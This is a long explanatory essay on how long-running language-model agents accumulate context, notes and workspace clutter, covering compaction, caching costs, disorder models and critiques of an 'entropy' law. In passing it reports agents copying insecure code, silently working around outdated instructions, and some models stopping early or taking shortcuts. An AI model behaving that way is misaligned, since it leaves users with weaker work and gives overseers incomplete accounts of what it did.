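# Self-maintenance in long-running language-model agents: whether they must clear what they accumulate

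## What a long-running agent accumulates and how it can be cleared

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop: the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. People use agents for tasks such as repairing software and researching questions on the web. Some runs last for hours, and some agents return to the same project over many sessions for weeks. A long-running agent accumulates a transcript of everything so far, notes it wrote for later use, and files it created or changed. Some of this material stays useful, and some is outdated, wrong or merely bulky. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether an agent must have built-in ways to prune, summarise, correct or discard that material. Here, "upkeep" means any process that does so.

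### The loop and its bill

The model stores nothing between calls, so the software around it, which engineers call the harness, sends it a single long text each time containing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the history of the work. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the full text again.

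Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one such exchange in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model first replies with a request to print that file. The second call to the model contains everything in the first, plus the request and the file's contents. One user message can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each lengthens the text sent to the model.

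The text has a maximum length, the context window, which engineers measure in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Long before an agent reaches that maximum, the rereading adds up. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last, which makes

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,000 × 5,050 = 10.1 million tokens.

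Only 200,000 of those tokens are new, so the model reads the average token about fifty times. The total grows with the square of the number of steps, so 200 steps would need about 40 million. If the harness holds the context to 20,000 tokens, the first ten steps use 110,000 tokens and the other ninety use 20,000 each, for a total of about 1.9 million, roughly four fifths fewer than without clearing.

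The count overstates the cost, because providers charge less than full price for rereading. As a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that depend on all the tokens before it. Prompt caching stores those values and reuses them when the next request begins with exactly the same text. An agent that only adds to the end of its history benefits most. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists the prices for Claude Opus 5.5: $4 per million input tokens without caching, $5 to write tokens to the cache, and $0.20 to read them back. At those rates, the input for the 100-step run costs about $40 without caching and about $3 with it. OpenAI uses a similar scheme for its recent models, with cached reads at a tenth or a twentieth of the ordinary price. Real savings are smaller than in the ideal case, but still large. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), which tested caching on long tasks with many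 tool calls, measured savings of between 41% and 80% for agents on three providers' models.

But the match must be exact from the first token onward. According to Anthropic's documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, a change anywhere in the earlier text forces the system to recompute everything after it. Clearing old material is such a change. If the harness enforces the earlier agent's 20,000-token limit by dropping the oldest 2,000 tokens at every step, each request begins differently from the last, nothing matches, and the run costs about $7.60. That is two and a half times the cost of leaving the history alone, even though the model reads only a fifth as much text.

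How often the harness edits matters a great deal here. Suppose that it lets the context grow to 20,000 tokens, replaces the lot with a 2,000-token summary, and lets it grow again. The run then needs ten summaries and costs about $1.70, including the price of writing them, which beats both alternatives. (These sums leave out fixed instructions, the model's other output, and the cost of looking up again whatever the summaries lost.)

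Measurements on real agents also suggest that continual deletion can raise the bill when cached tokens are discounted. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) tested 21 rules for deleting older text on each of two coding agents. If every input token costs the same, deletion lowered the estimated bill in 26 of the 42 cases. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it lowered the bill in none and raised it significantly in 26. The rules rewrote text as soon as it was two turns old, so the most recent turns were repeatedly charged at full price throughout the run. The agents also spent effort fetching deleted material again. The study did not test rare, large cuts, so it is much stronger evidence against continual trimming than against occasional summaries. In a single run traced in *ReFold* (2026), hiding old tool results one after another cut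 the share of tokens served from the cache from 84% to 23%. Summaries also interrupted the cache, but the share recovered between them.

### Three places where material builds up

The context is only the most visible of the three. An agent that looks after a small shop's website might run the site's tests and get back three thousand lines of output, only one of which matters. After the agent fixes the fault, all three thousand lines stay in the context, and the agent rereads them at every later step.

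The same agent keeps a memory store of notes outside the context window that it can read later. One note gives the price of delivery to Ireland. The shop changes the price in March, but the note still has the old one. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a case where notes help, in which Claude plays the video game Pokémon and keeps tallies and maps across thousands of steps. After its context is cleared, the agent reads its notes and continues hours-long training in the game.

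An agent also accumulates material in its workspace, the files, code and documents that it changes and later rereads. The shop's workspace might hold a half-finished second version of the checkout page, which a later session mistakes for the live one. For a coding agent, the workspace is usually what matters most, since the user wants the code and not the conversation. But *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, lists copies of files, generated patches, intermediate results and tool output as things besides finished work that agents leave behind and often reread in later sessions.

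These three make up the agent's working state, and they do not stay consistent with one another. Anthropic notes that if a user edits a file Claude Code has already read, the old copy remains in the conversation. Material also moves between them. Many projects keep a file of standing instructions for agents alongside the code, and the harness copies it into the context before work starts, so an outdated line in that file enters the context of every session.

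The context has a hard limit, so the agent has to make room when it fills up, but a memory store or a folder of code can grow for years without any error message. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten memory systems, found that maintenance in many current systems is "weak or absent", with entries piling up indefinitely and no rule for freshness or removal.

### Ways of clearing

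Five operations come up again and again in this literature, and people often use their names loosely.

- Truncation drops the oldest part of the context and keeps the most recent turns. Nothing takes the place of what went.
- Clearing old tool results removes the bulky output of past tool calls but keeps the record that the agent made them. In Anthropic's *Context editing* the default is to start once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, keep the last three results, and leave a placeholder where each older one stood. Developers can also set a minimum amount to clear each time, so that a broken cache buys something worthwhile.
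- Compaction replaces earlier context with a summary so that the same session can continue. Anthropic's standard instructions ask the model to record the task, the current state, discoveries, next steps and the user's preferences, and also which approaches failed and why. In Codex, according to Bolin, the replacement includes an encrypted item, which a user cannot inspect.
- A context reset starts again with an empty context and a written handoff from the previous session. The new session gets a clean slate, and it knows only what the handoff and the files tell it.
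- Consolidation rewrites the memory store between tasks into fewer, more general entries. Anthropic's *Dreams* is one example, a background job that reads a store alongside transcripts of past sessions and writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. It leaves the old store untouched, so a person can reject the result.

The first four work on the context and the fifth on the memory store. None of them cleans up the workspace. If an agent leaves three versions of the checkout page there, either it deletes two of them as part of its ordinary work or someone else has to delete them.

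The operations also differ in how much they risk losing. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) argues for clearing tool results first, since an agent that loses the contents of a file can open it again. But a remark the user made once, forty steps ago, has no second copy unless the agent wrote it down.

### What "built-in" can mean

The claim that agents need built-in upkeep is hard to assess without knowing where the upkeep would be built in, and there are at least four possible places.

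The simplest way to clear what an agent accumulates is a fixed rule in the harness. Codex compacts the conversation whenever it passes a set number of tokens, regardless of what the agent is doing. Du's (2026) survey, *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes such rules as predictable and easy to debug, but says they don't take context into account.

A second option is to give the model tools for clearing its context and let it decide when to use them. *CTXAgent* (2026) offers two such tools. One replaces everything before a chosen point with a summary the model writes, and the other replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. The harness adds a reminder after every 25 batches of tool calls or 20,000 new tokens, but it never clears anything itself. The model is also instructed not to rewrite its history after every step, because of the effect on the cache.

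Developers can also train the behaviour into the model. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) described the model as the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes one way to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training favours what led to success. When space runs low during an attempt, the model writes a summary and continues from it. Because the summary counts as part of the attempt, training can discourage summaries that omit something vital, which tend to make the attempt fail.

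The fourth answer is to change the network itself. Du cites two designs from 2022, Memorizing Transformers and Recurrent Memory Transformers, which put memory layers inside the model. The system then carries information forward as numbers in the network rather than as text that a harness can edit.

Real systems combine these four approaches. In *CompactionRL*, summarisation starts at a fixed threshold, while training shapes what the summary keeps. But the approaches rest on claims of very different strength. Hardly anyone disputes that a harness needs some rule for a full context window. The claim that models need a different architecture, or special training in clearing what they accumulate, is much stronger, and evidence for the harness rule does little to support it.

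### Where the idea came from

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for much of this work. In *Generative Agents*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 simulated characters in a small town and kept a running list of each character's observations. According to Du, each entry had a time, an importance score and a numerical code that let the system find it by meaning. The characters periodically drew general reflections from the list and used them to plan. In *MemGPT*, Charles Packer and colleagues borrowed an idea from computer operating systems, which move data between a small fast memory and a large slow disk. They gave the model tools to move text between its context window and outside storage in the same way.

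Both papers were mainly about remembering more. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) criticizes most later work for concentrating on writing and reading entries and offering little on principled ways to remove them.

### A saving, a temporary aid or a necessity

People disagree about upkeep partly because they want it for different reasons. One reason is to save money. If that were the only reason, an agent with a large enough budget could keep its entire history, and whether to clear any of it would depend on the price of cached tokens in each case.

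Others treat upkeep as a workaround for the weaknesses of current models. In an account of its harnesses for building whole applications, Anthropic argues that each part of a harness rests on an assumption about where the model would fail without help, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. Its example is the context reset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it took to be its context limit. Compaction did not fix this, so resets became essential. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineers dropped the resets. They kept automatic compaction, so the example shows only that one form of upkeep became unnecessary.

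The strongest claim about upkeep is that sustained work is impossible without it. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) calls compaction a prerequisite for sustained work because a model's performance falls sharply as its context grows. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents continue after compaction, calls context management a fundamental requirement because the window is finite. The argument from finite windows is correct, since at 2,000 tokens a step even a million-token window is full after 500 steps. But it shows only that something must eventually leave the context, which a crude rule in the harness could handle, and it doesn't apply to a memory store or a workspace, where no limit forces removal. The argument from performance applies more widely, since it would hold even for an agent with plenty of room left, but it depends on a fact about models that could change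 with the next one. If upkeep is a condition of working at all, its benefit should persist in the best models even when the window is far from full and cost is not a concern, whereas the benefit of a temporary aid should shrink as models improve.

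## The case that agents create disorder faster than they clear it

People who think agents cannot work for long without upkeep usually argue that agents create disorder faster than they clear it. Disorder, often called "entropy" in this argument, means anything in the working state that is wrong, outdated or needlessly repeated, such as an old delivery price in the notes or a third copy of the same function. They argue that agents add such material as they work and also copy what they find, so existing faults lead to new ones, and that nothing in the basic loop removes any of it. On this view, a better model would slow the build-up but would not stop a long enough run from ending badly.

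### Why faults spread

Before a coding agent writes something new, it usually reads related code in the project and follows the same patterns. Users generally want this because new code should match the old, but the agent can copy bad patterns along with good ones. Suppose one page of a shop's website pastes whatever a customer types straight into a database command, which lets an attacker run commands too. An agent that reads this page before building a search page may repeat the flaw. The site then has two bad examples, and the next agent is more likely to read one.

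In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether insecure code in a project leads agents to write more of it. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a dangerous memory error, removed the code, and asked agents to write the missing part. Each task had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

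The effect was much weaker when agents had no need to read the bad code. In a second test, agents built small web applications alongside finished ones unrelated to the task, and scores were only 3.4 points lower with insecure applications present than with none. When the instructions said to follow the existing style, though, five insecure applications did more harm than one, which is the compounding the argument depends on.

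When the researchers asked agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw about 70% of the time. They could therefore catch many of these faults, but the ordinary task gave them no reason to look.

But good patterns also spread. Secure neighbours raised the share of secure applications by 4.4 percentage points compared with having none. Copying alone is therefore no reason to expect decline, since a clean project would tend to stay clean. For a project to get worse, agents must also introduce faults of their own and leave them in place.

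There is evidence that agents create disorder and leave it in place. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found duplicated logic in 13.8% of projects after one task and 50.8% after five, although the agents passed nearly as many tests as before. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) found that agents' code grew wordier about seven times as fast as code in human repositories. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents that met an outdated line in a project's standing instructions mostly worked around it. They said where the bad information came from in only 2 of 133 runs, so the line remains there for the next session.

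In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026), the developer Mario Zechner argues that people make the same kinds of mistake as agents, but a person can only write so much in a day, learns from some of the mistakes, and eventually finds the mess painful enough to fix. A large team of agents has none of these limits. Zechner adds that clearing gets harder as the mess grows. To merge two copies of a function, an agent must first find both, and the larger the codebase, the smaller the share of relevant code its searches turn up. Zechner gives no measurements, but if this is right, agents create disorder at a rising rate and clear it at a falling one.

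### OpenAI's Fridays

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the best-known case, a project at OpenAI. The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and allowed no human to write any of the code. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that a person or an agent accepts before they join the main code). Three engineers directed the work at first, and the team later grew to seven.

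Codex copied the patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. For a while the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they could not keep up with the output. So they wrote "golden principles" into the repository, mechanical rules such as preferring shared helper functions to new ones. Background Codex tasks now regularly scan the code for violations, update a quality grade for each area, and open small pull requests with fixes. An engineer can review most of these in under a minute. Another recurring agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code.

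Lopopolo compares the arrangement to garbage collection, which many programming languages use to reclaim memory that a program has stopped using. Lopopolo also compares technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later, to a high-interest loan best paid off in small instalments.

This only partly supports the argument. Disorder built up even with a capable model and skilled engineers in charge, and someone had to clear it. But the team did that by running more of the same agents on a schedule, without needing a new kind of model. In an interview for Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said tokens were cheap enough to maintain the code constantly, whereas teams at earlier jobs had let problems pile up and then spent weeks fixing them.

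The same interview suggests that Fridays were not enough because output grew. It went from about 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day in December to between 5 and 10 in January, after the team moved to GPT-5.2. (The summary of a later interview, Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), gives the starting figure as 3.5 per week. That looks like a slip, since three engineers working at that pace would have produced only about 230 pull requests in five months.) Agents do most of the clean-up work, but Tessl reports that a person still approves or rejects their proposals and that later runs learn from those decisions.

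This evidence comes from one team's account, which gives no count of faults before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether disorder fell, levelled off or grew more slowly. Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a commentary from the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler adds that the measures all concern the code's internal quality, and that the account does not explain how the team checked that the product did what it should. Lopopolo acknowledged in the post that the team does not know how such a codebase holds together over years, and warned in the Latent Space interview against assuming that results from a brand-new repository apply generally.

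A short web note, *Entropy management must scale with generation throughput*, turns the episode into a rule that clean-up must grow in proportion to output, or quality will fall as output rises. The note relies mainly on OpenAI's account, so it states the lesson more clearly but adds hardly any new evidence.

### When disorder levels off and when it runs away

A little arithmetic shows when that rule holds. Let D be the amount of disorder at the start of a day. During the day, agents introduce g new faults of their own and copy a fraction r of the existing ones, and some process clears part of the total:

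next D = D + g + rD − clearing

This example uses made-up values, g = 5 and r = 0.04, so only the shape of the result matters. In the first case, clearing removes a share c of the existing disorder each day, so the daily change is g − (c − r)D. With c = 0.06, this is 5 − 0.02D. A clean project gains 5 units of disorder on its first day, but the daily gain falls to 3 at D = 100 and to zero at D = 250. Disorder therefore levels off at g/(c − r) = 250, even though agents keep making faults and copying them. A project that starts clean gets halfway to that level in about 34 days.

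Now suppose that clearing removes a fixed amount, k = 8 units a day, as a team with fixed hours might. The day's change is 5 + 0.04D − 8, which is zero when D = (k − g)/r = 75. Disorder shrinks if it starts below 75 and grows if it starts above. With the same agents and the same effort from the team, a project that starts at 70 units is clean in about ten weeks, while one that starts at 80 has around 330 after 100 days and passes 1,000 about a month later.

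| New faults a day (g) | Copying rate (r) | Clearing each day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 6% of D | levels off at 250 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 5% of D | levels off at 500 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 4% of D | rises by 5 a day without end |
| 5 | 0.04 | 8 units | falls to zero from below 75, runs away from above 75 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 6% of D | runs away |
| 10 | 0.08 | 12% of D | levels off at 250 |

In the last two rows, the agents write twice as much code in a day, so they introduce new faults and copy existing ones twice as quickly. The clean-up rate that used to hold disorder at 250 can no longer contain it, and doubling that rate restores the old level exactly. Clean-up must therefore scale with output. OpenAI's Fridays were close to the fixed kind of clearing, and its background tasks are at least an attempt at the proportional kind.

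Human review capacity is often fixed as well. In *The Final Bottleneck*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) compares the situation to a bathtub that overflows however large you make it, and cites the more than 2,500 pull requests then waiting at OpenClaw, an open-source agent project. A queue like that shows that reviewers are falling behind, but not that the code is getting worse, since the queued changes haven't been merged yet.

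The same equation can represent Zechner's worry about search if the clearing share c shrinks as disorder D grows. Suppose c starts at 6% and falls by three percentage points for every 1,000 units of D. Disorder then levels off at about 293 instead of 250, but if it ever passed about 1,700, it would keep growing. If c falls more than twice as fast as that, no stable level exists, and disorder keeps growing even in a project that starts clean, though the project could look healthy for months.

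Maintenance can overwhelm a team even if faults don't create more faults. The essay *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* assumes only that each month spent writing code creates ten days of maintenance in the following year and five days in every year after that. The team then spends more than half its time on maintenance after about two and a half years. If an agent doubles the team's output without making the code easier to maintain, the productivity gain is gone in 19 months. The essay concludes that doubling output requires code that needs half as much maintenance. Its inputs are guesses at what a crowd of developers might say, so the dates mean little, but the outcome does depend on how fast the team produces code and how much maintenance that code needs.

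### What anyone has measured

The clearest report of disorder levelling off comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes hundreds of agents building a web browser for a week, at up to about 1,000 commits (saved changes) an hour. At first the team required every commit to be free of errors, and work stopped while many agents tried to fix the same small problem. The team then let agents commit imperfect code and trust others to fix it. Lin reports that the error rate stayed "small and constant". During another run a large restructuring left the code badly broken, and the agents got it working again within a few days.

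That is a company's description of its own system, and the browser was a research project not meant for outside use. Lin also says a final round of fixes is necessary before any release. Even so, the project is a counterexample to the idea that agents' errors always compound. The errors Lin mentions, such as typing mistakes and mismatched interfaces, stop the program from building, so the next agent notices them. A duplicated function or an insecure database command does not stop the build, so it is easier to miss. Agents may well clear almost all of the errors that break the build and almost none of the others, in which case an average over both kinds would be of little use to an engineer.

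*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) applies an equation very like the one above to conversations. Its D is the gap between a model's word-by-word predictions and those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, that is given the user's original goal. Each turn changes the gap by an amount that depends on its current size, plus random noise, and reminders of the goal reduce it. Over conversations of about eight to ten turns, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, the gap fluctuated around a steady level.

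Dongre and colleagues' own estimates suggest that little accumulated even without reminders. They plotted each turn's change in the gap against its current size and found slopes of roughly −1 or steeper in the runs without reminders. The slope would be −1 if each turn's gap were unrelated to the last. This is decent evidence that the gap need not keep growing in a short chat, but it is weak evidence about repositories, where mistakes stay in the files from one day to the next.

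*Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) gives managers a version of the equation in which the debt in an agent system is a score from 0 to 1. Each period, remediation removes a share of the debt, and hurried changes or a supplier's updates add more. The equation has no copying term, so with steady inputs any constant clean-up effort leads to a stable level. For example, if remediation removes a tenth of the debt each period and new debt adds 0.03, the score settles at 0.3. This stability follows from leaving out copying, which the paper doesn't show to be unimportant.

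The argument that agents will collapse without upkeep depends on the rates of new faults, copying and clearing, and none of these works measures all three together in one project. The rates probably also differ between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a comparison of five coding agents in real projects, found that on several measures code quality and later maintenance differed more between agents than between agents and people. The clearing rate is also changing. *Strategic Technical Debt* (2026) points out that agents make it easier to reorganise old code as well as to write new code, but it expects debt to build up faster anyway if nobody can see which shortcuts will cause serious problems later.

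### Liu's Entropy Principle

One paper claims to have settled the matter with a law. Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that disorder in agent systems grows exponentially unless something outside the model constrains it. The argument starts from 22 premises in six groups:

- Natural language is ambiguous, and models choose their words partly at random.
- Agents lose information when they pass it to one another.
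- Memory systems drop, distort or fail to retrieve what they stored.
- Errors travel through long tasks before anyone detects them.
- Corrections come late, in the same ambiguous language, and may not last into the next session.
- Small deviations add up, complexity speeds this up, and the system has no way to get rid of them.

Most of these are reasonable descriptions of things that can go wrong. Liu then defines the system's entropy as

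S = w₁(1 − C) + w₂(1 − A) + w₃(1 − K)

where C is how faithfully agents pass on information, A is accuracy on tasks, and K is how consistent the system's knowledge stays between sessions. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the weights add up to 1. The law is S(t) = S₀·e^(αt), with α about 0.0046 per round of interaction for Liu's reference system of five agents. At that rate S doubles every 150 rounds and grows tenfold in 500.

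The definition of S eventually conflicts with the law. Because S is a weighted average of three numbers between 0 and 1, it can never exceed 1. A system that starts at 0.1 would reach 1 after 500 rounds, and the formula gives impossible values after that. Liu reports that an exponential curve fits the data closely, but a curve that later flattens can look much the same early on. The formula also implies that a system with no disorder at the start never acquires any, which is odd because many of the premises describe new errors appearing from nowhere. In terms of the equation above, Liu has set g to zero and assumed that copying always outpaces clearing.

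The paper also gives conflicting values for α. The text gives 0.0046, but a figure labels the unprotected system 0.040, almost nine times as high. At 0.040, disorder would double every 17 rounds. Even the fully protected system in the figure, at 0.008, decays faster than the reference system in the text.

The paper cites more than 40,000 trials, but the main tests don't follow a system as it ages. In the relay tests, one agent passes information to another and Liu counts how many key points survive. In one scenario, 87.40% survived in the run of about 3,000 trials and 87.36% in the run of about 10,000. More trials make an average more reliable but don't show whether an agent gets worse with use. In another set of tests, several workers write to the same file at once, which corrupts data in ordinary software too. When some workers read while others wrote, corruption fell from 34% with two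 workers to 7% with ten, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that complexity increases disorder. In the tests on realistic tasks, every group produced correct files 100% of the time, including the group with no protection.

Liu does have figures for longer chains of steps. Consistency was 87.4% at two steps, 51.8% at five and 23.5% at ten. Each step loses around 15% of the consistency that remains, so disorder rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The figures therefore show order decaying exponentially, not disorder growing exponentially.

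The most interesting figures come from Liu's records of a working system, where agents' adherence to established rules fell from 94% in the first ten of about 200 consecutive sessions to 61% in the last twenty or so. These figures do measure change over running time, and a drop that large would matter to anyone who runs such a system. But two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential, and records like these can't separate the effect of age from that of a change in the tasks or a growing list of rules.

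The most serious problem is the premise that agent systems have no "entropy sink", meaning no mechanism for getting rid of accumulated errors. Tests, code review, compaction and people deleting old files all do this, imperfectly. Assuming that nothing clears disorder amounts to assuming that it grows, which is what the argument was supposed to show. Liu's conclusion is more careful than the paper's title, since it applies only without external constraints. Liu then proposes such constraints, a monitoring system and a set of protocols, and reports that they cut losses and corruption to zero in the relay and shared-file tests. Liu designed the constraints, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests but not, by itself, to dismiss the results. The results also show that clearing can work, at least in those tests.

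### Why physics doesn't help

Calling this disorder "entropy" does not show that it is inevitable. In physics, entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system are compatible with its overall state, and under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall. A system that exchanges energy with its surroundings can lower its own entropy, as the inside of a refrigerator does. An agent is not isolated either, since it takes in electricity, test results and complaints from users. So even if the second law applied to untidy code, it would not prevent an agent from tidying up.

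Liu's S is a weighted average of three scores, not a count of arrangements. The user picks the weights for each application, and if one score improves while another worsens, the weights determine whether "entropy" rose or fell. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), a study of models that direct other agents, appeared in the same month with a different "entropy" curve, which combines an oscillating part with a part for accumulating context.

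Entropy in information theory, which measures unpredictability, fits even less well. A repository where agents have copied the same mistake a hundred times is more uniform and easier to compress than one with a hundred different solutions. The copying that worries Lopopolo and Zechner can therefore lower this kind of entropy. Like the comparison between memory consolidation and sleep, the entropy analogy might suggest what to look for, but it can't supply the rates at which agents create and clear disorder.

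A more modest claim holds without the physics. Small faults that set off no alarm can build up in an agent's working state, and they will keep building up if they are cleared too slowly or not at all. Liu also makes the useful point that a rule written only in an agent's notes or instructions can be lost as they decay. Liu's example of a more durable safeguard is a script that deletes files only if it finds a verified backup, which works the same way in session 200 as in session 1, whatever the agent has forgotten. Lopopolo's team seems to have acted on a similar idea, since it enforces much of its code's structure with automatic checks that run outside the model.

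## Three cases against making agents tidy themselves

Many engineers accept that agents accumulate faults but doubt that agents should have to clean up after themselves. Some expect better models to cope with whatever builds up. Others would delete nothing and control only what the model reads at each step. A third group would replace each agent with a new one before much accumulates.

### Waiting for better models

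The best-documented case of a better model making upkeep unnecessary is Anthropic's experience with context resets, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed and Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early, a habit the engineers called "context anxiety". Anthropic suggests that compaction didn't cure it because the agent continues from a shortened history instead of starting fresh. Resets did cure it, but they made the harness more complicated, slowed each run and used extra tokens, and they depended on the handoff containing everything the new agent needed. Anthropic gives no success rates for either method, so we don't know how much better resets worked.

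Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets left over after the move to Opus 4.5 "dead weight". Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says more generally that developers should keep asking "what can I stop doing?", because machinery built for an older model can hold back a newer one.

The engineers later removed more of their harness, which had divided each build into stages of one feature apiece and had a second agent test the result after every stage. They first tried a drastic cut but could not match the earlier performance, so they began removing one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the stages turned out to be unnecessary. In one test, the agent worked coherently for over two hours on a music-production program, as part of a run that took about four hours and cost $124. The testing agent was still useful. It found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that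 the record button didn't record. Automatic compaction stayed on throughout, so even the simplified harness relied on upkeep.

Sources disagree about when context anxiety disappeared. Prabaker and Wilson (2026), both Anthropic staff, attribute it to Opus 4.5 in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* and say it ended with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's written accounts put the change one step earlier. Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, reports that engineers at Cursor preferred a GPT model to Opus for extended work because Opus tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Osmani doesn't say which version of Opus they used, and an agent can stop early for reasons unrelated to its context.

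Anthropic's own figures also don't suggest that compaction is a temporary aid. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% whatever its compaction budget. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 climbed to 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Some of that gap must come from the newer models being better at searching, and Anthropic doesn't give their scores without compaction. Still, the newer models could use the extra budget, which didn't help Sonnet 4.5. *Slipstream* (2026) also describes compaction as routine in long runs, with agent systems often starting it well before the context window is full.

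### How long agents run, and with what help

People often confuse how long an agent can run with how hard a task it can complete when they cite long runs as evidence that models can now manage by themselves. METR, a research organisation, estimates models' "time horizons", meaning the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that a model completes half the time. Prabaker and Wilson put this at about one hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and twelve for Opus 4.6. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026), another talk from Anthropic, puts the strongest later models at twelve hours or more. An agent might finish a twelve-hour task in forty minutes, so these figures measure the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent can keep going.

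Agents also run for a long time in practice. According to Osmani, Anthropic reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding by Sonnet 4.5 in internal tests, including a run that produced an 11,000-line chat application. But Sonnet 4.5 is the model whose context anxiety made resets essential, so a long run is weak evidence about upkeep unless we also know how the harness worked. In Osmani's other example, Opus 4.6 spent a few days building a physics program whose results were within 1% of a standard program's. The agent kept a plan file and a log of its work, and a loop sent it back whenever it claimed to have finished.

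OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, was much larger. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents working at once solved it about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT‑6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form a computer could check.

People intervened several times. They moved agents from other problems, gave them the solution to a related question about fluids, and switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents, then wrote new prompts from the results. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance. Collecting insights this way is a form of consolidation across agents, and people decided when to do it.

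OpenAI does not describe how it managed each agent's context, but the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving this problem. That averages 13 million for each of 10,000 agents, not counting what they read, though the real average could be lower because more than one group worked on the problem. Large commercially available context windows hold about a million tokens. Unless the internal model's window is far larger, old text must have left the agents' contexts many times, or new agents must have replaced old ones. So the run shows that agents can sustain very hard work for days, but not that they can do so without upkeep.

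### Keeping everything and choosing what to show

Another objection to clearing is that it forces a decision too early. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a transcript an agent will need later, so any permanent deletion may remove something important. In Martin's example, an agent changes a program and runs the tests, and one test fails because the program mishandles empty input. Compaction then produces a summary that mentions only that the tests ran. After ordinary compaction, that summary is the agent's entire history. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that it is also all the next round of compaction has to work with, so later summaries cannot recover the lost detail.

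Anthropic built Managed Agents, a hosted service for long-running agents, to avoid this. The service records every event in an append-only log outside the context window. The harness still decides what the model sees, but it can fetch any stretch of the log by position. An agent can carry on from where it last stopped reading, look at the steps just before something went wrong, or reread the background before it acts. The harness can also shorten or rearrange what it fetches before passing it to the model. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic kept storage separate from selection because its engineers can't predict what context management future models will need.

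*Avalon-M1* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for teams of agents. The harness clears old tool results and then compacts the conversation, but the agent can still look up the original detail in a record of its own activity.

Both systems still clear the context, but they make the losses reversible. This is an improvement only if the agent realises that something is missing. In Martin's example, an agent that reads "tests ran" has no obvious reason to look for a failed test. It is also unclear from Anthropic's published figures how much the log helps. The typical wait for an agent's first output fell by about 60%, but that came from starting work before the agent's computing environment was ready, not from rereading old events. And a complete log does not tidy the workspace. It may record how a shop's website came to have three versions of its checkout page, but the next agent can still confuse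 them because all three are still there.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, go further and keep even the original input out of the context. Suppose a user supplies 50,000 customer messages and asks how many are complaints. The system stores the messages as a variable in a Python session and tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to get at it. The model then works through it by writing code:

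1. It prints a few messages to see how they are laid out.
2. It writes a loop that splits the messages into batches and sends each batch to a fresh call of a language model, which labels every message as a complaint or not.
3. The code saves the labels in a second variable, counts the complaints and returns the total.

Only a short extract of what the code prints enters the main model's context. If each turn adds c tokens to a window of K tokens, the model gets about K/c turns. But one turn can launch thousands of calls, so the input can be far longer than the window.

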